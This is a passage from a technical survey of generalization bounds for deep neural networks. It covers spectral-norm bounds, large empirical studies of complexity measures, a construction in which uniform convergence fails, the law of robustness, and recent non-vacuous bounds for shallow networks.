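Ma and Ying also control the slope near each training point, by assuming that the weight gradient cannot grow too much when the weights move slightly. Their bound on the mean squared test error is of order $n^{1/k}\delta^2$, plus a term for test inputs further than $\delta$ from every training input. Here $k$ is the order to which training is stable. For data that fill $d$ dimensions, $\delta$ is of order $n^{-1/d}$, so the bound shrinks as $n$ grows only if $k>d/2$. Even without the factor $n^{1/k}$, ten-dimensional data give $\delta^2\approx0.11$ at 50,000 examples, ignoring constants.

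## How well the bounds match the behaviour of trained networks

Researchers test a generalization bound on trained networks by checking whether it is below the largest possible error, whether it rises and falls with the measured gap when training conditions change, and whether lowering it improves test error. A bound can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a bound that is always a million times the true gap ranks networks perfectly but is too large to guarantee anything about them.

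A bound above 1 on the error rate is vacuous because no classifier's error rate can exceed 1. Most norm-based bounds for deep networks, including Bartlett and colleagues' spectral bound, are far above 1.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* explains why the other two tests are harder to interpret. If penalising a quantity doesn't help, the penalty may have made optimisation harder, or ordinary gradient descent may already keep the quantity small. If a quantity correlates with the gap, both may depend on a third factor, such as batch size, which could affect the norms and the gap separately.

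### True and random labels

Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and again with random ones. They switched off weight decay and batch normalisation and used the same learning rate throughout. The network can memorise random training labels, but its test error stays near 90%, the error rate of random guessing among ten classes, because new random labels are unpredictable.

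The product of the spectral norms, $P$, was much larger for random labels and rose with the generalization gap during training. The Euclidean norm of all the weights did not follow the gap in this way. The published curves do not show absolute size because they are rescaled so that the two curves for random labels meet.

$P$ also kept growing after the gap had levelled off. Dividing $P$ by the margin removed this growth, as the theory suggests. The margins looked much the same for true and random labels, but after division by the spectral complexity and the size of the inputs, they were clearly smaller for random labels. The normalised margins were largest for MNIST, the easiest of the data sets.

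Weight decay barely changed the normalised margins at any strength, and it had little effect on test error. One likely reason is that rescaling the weights of a ReLU network without biases leaves the spectral bound unchanged, so weight decay can shrink the weights without lowering the bound. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether lowering the bound would improve test error.

### Thousands of networks

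*Fantastic Generalization Measures* tested less extreme changes than random labels by varying seven training choices: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. Using three values for each gave 2,187 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Training stopped at a cross-entropy loss of 0.01 so that differences in fit to the training data would not explain differences in the generalization gap. Repeated runs and a second data set, the house numbers in SVHN, brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

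The study compares over 40 measures using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs of networks that a measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. A perfect measure has $\tau=1$, and random guessing gives 0 on average. However, a measure can score well by tracking a single training choice. One that captured depth perfectly but was otherwise random would reach $\tau=0.36$. The study therefore also calculates $\tau$ among networks that differ in only one choice, and averages the results over the seven choices. The depth measure scores 0.11 on this average.

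| Measure | Overall $\tau$ | Controlled average | Only depth varies | Only dropout varies | Only weight decay varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.91 | −0.76 | −0.07 |
| Frobenius distance from initialization | −0.26 | −0.34 | 0.53 | −0.83 | −0.67 |
| Frobenius norm of the weights | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.33 | −0.52 | 0.12 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
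| Sharpness, scaled to each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| True gap plus random noise of 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.39 |

The path norm combines the products of the weights along every path from an input to an output. The sharpness measure is large if a small change to the weights, relative to their size, can spoil the fit to the training data. The sharpness measure's controlled average is slightly higher than the average for the true generalization gap with a little noise added.

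The spectral bound ranks only 23% of pairs correctly. Depth accounts for much of this, because the deeper networks in the study had smaller gaps, while the bound's product over layers tends to grow with depth. Measuring distances from zero instead of from the initial weights improved the correlation but left it negative. The bound still contains information about the gap, since it has the highest score of the norm-based measures in the table on a test that ignores the direction of the relationship.

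The accuracy gains from spectral penalties in an earlier section come from a different kind of comparison, though they seem to conflict with these results. There, a penalty lowers the norms while the other settings stay fixed. In the correlation study, other settings change too, and some, such as dropout, raise the norms while reducing the gap. Dropout had the same effect in Hoffman and colleagues' experiments. When only weight decay varied, the spectral bound had almost no relation to the gap, which fits the AlexNet result.

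The study also does not contradict the AlexNet experiment, because the bound can distinguish a task that a network can learn from one it can only memorise and still fail to rank networks that have all learned the same task.

### The worst case instead of the average

A measure that does well on average can still be wrong every time in some settings. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, therefore looked at each comparison separately. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with different learning rates, widths, depths and sample sizes. For each comparison, they took two settings that differed in one respect, ran each ten times, and counted how often a measure picked the wrong setting as having the larger gap. They left out differences too small to distinguish from noise. They evaluated 24 measures on over 1.6 million pairs of networks.

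Every measure failed completely in at least one comparison, picking the wrong setting in all the runs. This is a severe standard, because one bad comparison among many is enough to fail it. The breakdown by type of change is more informative:

- **Sample size.** Most measures correctly predicted that more data reduces the gap. Some bounds based on Frobenius norms rose instead, mainly for shallow and narrow networks.
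- **Depth.** Many measures were wrong in most comparisons. A few PAC-Bayesian measures did better. One of them worked well for a change from three to four layers but failed completely from four to five.
- **Width.** Only 328 of 4,000 comparisons showed a difference larger than the noise, and every measure was almost always wrong in at least one of them.
- **Learning rate.** Norm-based measures did better than the others.

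*Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) applied the same method to medical images. Flatness and path measures were the most robust, some spectral measures did reasonably well, and Frobenius measures came last.

Dziugaite and colleagues do not expect a bound to keep predicting the error after every possible change. Their example is a support vector machine, a linear classifier with the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. One bound on its error is proportional to the norm of its weights. If we double the weights after training, the norm doubles but every prediction stays the same. The norm predicts the error only because training finds the smallest weights that satisfy the margin requirement.

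### Bounds that grow with the sample

A bound with $\sqrt n$ in the denominator falls as the sample grows only if the numerator grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$. The numerator contains the norms of the trained weights, which depend on the sample. With five layers, a 32% rise in each spectral norm multiplies their product by four, which cancels the benefit of sixteen times as much data.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found in many experiments that norm-based bounds can increase with the size of the training set, even though the test error falls. This is a more serious problem than large constants, because better constants could not correct the trend.

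One possible cause of the mismatch is that networks have large margins only close to their training points, which would make the training margins misleading. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, tested this idea and found no strong evidence for it. The thesis instead attributes the mismatch to uniform convergence, the method used to derive most of these bounds.

### An example where uniform convergence fails

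Nagarajan and Kolter constructed learning problems, including a linear one, in which gradient descent succeeds but every two-sided uniform convergence bound is close to 1. This holds even if the bound covers only the classifiers that gradient descent produces.

Let each input have one signal coordinate, equal to the label $y=\pm1$ divided by $\sqrt n$, and 100,000 coordinates of Gaussian noise. The noise vector $z$ has squared length close to 2. With $n=1{,}000$ examples, one step of gradient descent on the logistic loss from zero weights gives, up to a constant factor, $w=\sum_i y_ix_i$. For an example with label $y$ and noise $z$, the score times the label is

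$$y\,(w\cdot x)=1+y\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,z_i\cdot z .$$

For new examples, the sum has a standard deviation of 0.2, so the classifier gets about three in ten million wrong. For a training example, the sum also contains the squared length of the example's own noise, which raises the result to about 3.

Reversing the sign of every noise vector in the sample changes the result on each example to about $1-2=-1$, so the classifier gets practically all of them wrong. But Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample is exactly as likely as the original. A uniform bound has to hold on typical samples for every classifier that training produces from typical samples, so it must allow a difference of almost 1 between the empirical and the true risk.

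On the reversed sample, the empirical risk is 1 and the true risk is nearly 0, so the generalization gap is about $-1$. This failure is harmless because the empirical risk overestimates the true risk. The argument does not rule out a bound that limits only how far the true risk exceeds the empirical risk. But it does apply to bounds derived from Rademacher complexity, which controls the gap in both directions because the random signs are symmetric. In the example, the norm-based Rademacher term for a linear classifier is 2.45 at a margin of 2.

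The signal in this example becomes weaker as $n$ grows, so each sample size has its own distribution. The example doesn't show that uniform convergence fails for ordinary image data.

One way around the problem, which Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy proposed in 2020, is to apply uniform convergence to a simpler substitute for the trained classifier. In the example, deleting the noise weights leaves a classifier that uses one coordinate, makes no errors on the sample or the population, and almost always agrees with the trained one. In practice, it is hard to find such a substitute without knowing which part of the input is noise.

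Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro suggested in the same year that a uniform bound should cover only models with zero training error. This removes the problematic pairs, because the classifier in the example has an error rate of 1 on the reversed sample. They used the idea to explain why linear regression can fit noisy data exactly and still predict well.

### The law of robustness

Norms can also grow with the sample because fitting more noisy labels requires a steeper function. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove how steep it must be for a model with $p$ parameters and $d$-dimensional inputs. Labels again lie between $-1$ and 1, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise level, the average variance of the label given the input. With high probability, every model in the class with mean squared training error at most $\sigma^2-\varepsilon$ satisfies

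$$L(f)\;\ge\;\tilde\Omega\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\right),$$

where $\tilde\Omega$ hides constants and logarithms. About $n$ parameters are normally enough to fit $n$ labels, but fitting them with a Lipschitz constant of order 1 takes about $nd$. For 60,000 inputs with 784 dimensions, $\sqrt{nd/p}$ is 28 for 60,000 parameters, 6.9 for a million and 1 for 47 million.

The proof is short for labels decided by coin tosses. Its main assumption, isoperimetry, is that for every $L$-Lipschitz function

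$$\Pr\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge s\big)\le2\exp\Big(-\frac{ds^2}{2cL^2}\Big)$$

with a moderate constant $c$. Gaussian inputs of typical length 1 satisfy it. A function that fits the labels exactly must equal $+1$ at about half of the examples and $-1$ at the rest. Since $f$ stays close to its mean, at least one of these values has probability at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. The chance that one fixed function fits all $n$ labels is then at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$, ignoring constants. Among $N$ functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most

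$$\exp\Big(\log N-\frac{nd}{L^2}\Big),$$

which is tiny unless $L$ is at least of order $\sqrt{nd/\log N}$. A fine grid on $p$ bounded parameters has $\log N$ of order $p$, up to a logarithm.

#### The law as a generalization bound in reverse

Up to constants, isoperimetry is the transport inequality $T_1(\tau)$ with $\tau=2c/d$. The covering bound for Lipschitz losses therefore applies. As before, a model that fits $\varepsilon$ below the noise level has a gap of at least $\varepsilon$. Leaving out the discretisation error,

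$$\varepsilon\;\le\;\text{generalization gap}\;\le\;L\sqrt{\frac{2c\,(t+\Lambda)}{nd}},$$

where $\Lambda$ is the logarithm of the covering number, of order $p$, and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. Solving for $L$ gives the law for coin-toss labels. For squared loss with predictions between $-1$ and 1, $L$ is at most four times the model's own constant. Bubeck and Sellke also state a bound of this kind, for any bounded Lipschitz loss.

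Combining the two inequalities shows why norm bounds may fail to shrink as the sample size $n$ grows. If a network of fixed size keeps fitting noisy labels, its Lipschitz constant $L$ grows at least like $\sqrt n$, so $L/\sqrt n$ cannot fall. The product of spectral norms is at least as large as $L$, so it also grows at least like $\sqrt n$. However, standard image sets have few wrong labels, so noise probably does not fully explain the growth that Nagarajan and Kolter measured.

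No similar law holds for the root-mean-square gradient norm. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit every label and still have an exponentially small mean squared gradient, as with the narrow cones in an earlier section. Gao's gradient bound is consistent with this because it includes a smoothness term. For data that satisfy $T_2$ with a constant of order $1/d$, reversing the bound shows that a model with a small gradient norm must have a smoothness constant of at least order $\varepsilon nd/p$, up to logarithms.

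#### Assumptions and real data

The noise assumption is necessary because without noise the class might contain a smooth function that predicts every label correctly. The parameters must also be bounded by some power of $n$ and $d$. Otherwise one very large parameter could serve as an index into a list of all Lipschitz functions, and there would be no trade-off with $p$. The inputs may come from a mixture of isoperimetric distributions, which allows separate clusters. The constants are again large, and for a single cluster, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about five million examples.

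The rate is close to the best possible. In high dimension, random inputs are far apart, so we can place a smooth bump of the right height at each one. Storing the positions and heights takes $n(d+1)$ parameters, and the resulting function has a Lipschitz constant of order 1.

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with an earlier experiment that trained networks on MNIST to resist small changes to the input. Accuracy under such changes rose from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. Because images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, Bubeck and Sellke use an effective dimension $d$ between 15 and 150, which puts $nd$ between one and ten million. Counting only the labels would suggest tens of thousands of parameters. They call the comparison highly speculative. The experiment measured robustness on test images in the $\ell_\infty$ norm,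 while the law concerns the training error and the Euclidean Lipschitz constant.

### A version for classifiers

A classifier's predictions jump from one class to another, so they have no finite Lipschitz constant. The scores behind them can have one, but rescaling the scores can make it as small as we like without changing any prediction. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore extends the law using class stability, the average distance $S(f)$ from an input to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently.

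They consider a finite class of two-class classifiers, with $p$ now the logarithm of their number and $p\ge n$. Suppose the best classifier in the class has a true error rate $R^*\ge\varepsilon$. Under isoperimetry and mild conditions on the shape of the classes, with high probability every classifier with training error at most $R^*-\varepsilon$ satisfies

$$S(f)\;<\;\max\left\{\frac{3K}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{cp}{nd}},\ \sqrt{\frac{8c}{d}\log\frac{6K}{\varepsilon}}\right\},$$

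where $K$ is a constant. The inverse $1/S$ takes the place of the Lipschitz constant. A classifier with $p$ close to $n$ can have a stability of order $1/\sqrt d$ at most, and a stability of order 1 requires $p$ of order $nd$.

A highly stable classifier can still be inaccurate. The signed distance to the decision boundary is 1-Lipschitz, so under isoperimetry it stays within about $1/\sqrt d$ of its mean. If the stability is much larger than this, almost all inputs lie on the same side of the boundary. For example, a classifier could predict $+1$ everywhere except in tiny balls around the training inputs with label $-1$. It would fit coin-toss labels perfectly and be very stable, but half of its predictions on new inputs would be wrong. A hyperplane that cuts Gaussian inputs of typical length 1 in half has a stability of only 0.028 for $d=784$. A classifier can be both accurate and highly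 stable only if the data lie in separate clusters and, according to the paper, its results extend to such data.

For infinite classes, distance in the input space is not enough. The classifiers given by the sign of $w\tanh(x)$ change every prediction when $w$ passes through zero, so a grid on $w$ doesn't cover them. The bound for infinite classes instead uses the average absolute score divided by the score's Lipschitz constant. This ratio never exceeds the class stability, and rescaling the scores doesn't change it.

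In tests on networks of different widths that reached at least 99% training accuracy on MNIST or CIFAR-10, stability rose with width and followed test accuracy, while the usual weight norms did not. The tests covered at most five widths per architecture, and the fully connected networks reached only about 50% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. Because width changed throughout, it could have caused the trends in both stability and test accuracy.

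### Bounds below 1

Some recent bounds do pass the numerical test, at least for small problems. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, report values below 1 for networks with one hidden layer, with all terms and constants included. For a network with one output, their bound depends mainly on

$$\kappa=\sum_{j=1}^m|v_j|\,\|w_j-w_j^0\|,$$

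where $w_j$ and $v_j$ are the weights into and out of hidden unit $j$, and $w_j^0$ is the initial value of $w_j$. By the triangle inequality, training the hidden layer has changed the output on an input $x$ by at most $\kappa\|x\|$ for a ReLU network, compared with the same output weights and the initial hidden layer.

The proof splits the hidden units by how far they have moved. For units that moved very little, it applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the layer as a whole. For the others, it divides each unit's change in output by the distance its weights have moved. This gives $\kappa$ times the largest complexity of a single unit, and that complexity depends on the width only logarithmically. A separate term accounts for the random features in the initial hidden layer.

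Lei and Xie tested the bound on networks trained to tell ones from sevens in MNIST, with 13,007 training images, and aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, with 10,000. The networks had between 64 and 262,144 hidden units for MNIST, and up to 131,072 for CIFAR-10. The largest had over 200 million weights. In these experiments, $\kappa$ hardly depended on the width and was much smaller than the same sum measured from zero. None of the other bounds they evaluated stayed below 1 in every setting.

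The result depends on the network staying close to its initialization. For the largest MNIST network with inputs of length 1, the constants in the complexity theorem mean that $\kappa$ contributes at most about $0.28\,\kappa$ to the bound. So even without the other terms, $\kappa$ must be below about 3.6 to guarantee a bound below 1. Training stopped once the training error fell below 0.1, or after 20 epochs for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10, which limited how far the weights could move.

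A value below 1 is also a weak guarantee for two classes, since guessing is right half the time. The training loss and the bound on the gap must add up to less than one half to show that the network beats guessing.

Peng and colleagues' information-theoretic bound came close to the measured gap for deeper networks, but it requires held-out examples. With 2,000 of them, Hoeffding's inequality already shows, with 95% confidence, that a fixed network's true error is at most 2.7 percentage points above its held-out error. Dziugaite and colleagues note that such a test gives a precise number but doesn't explain why the network generalises.
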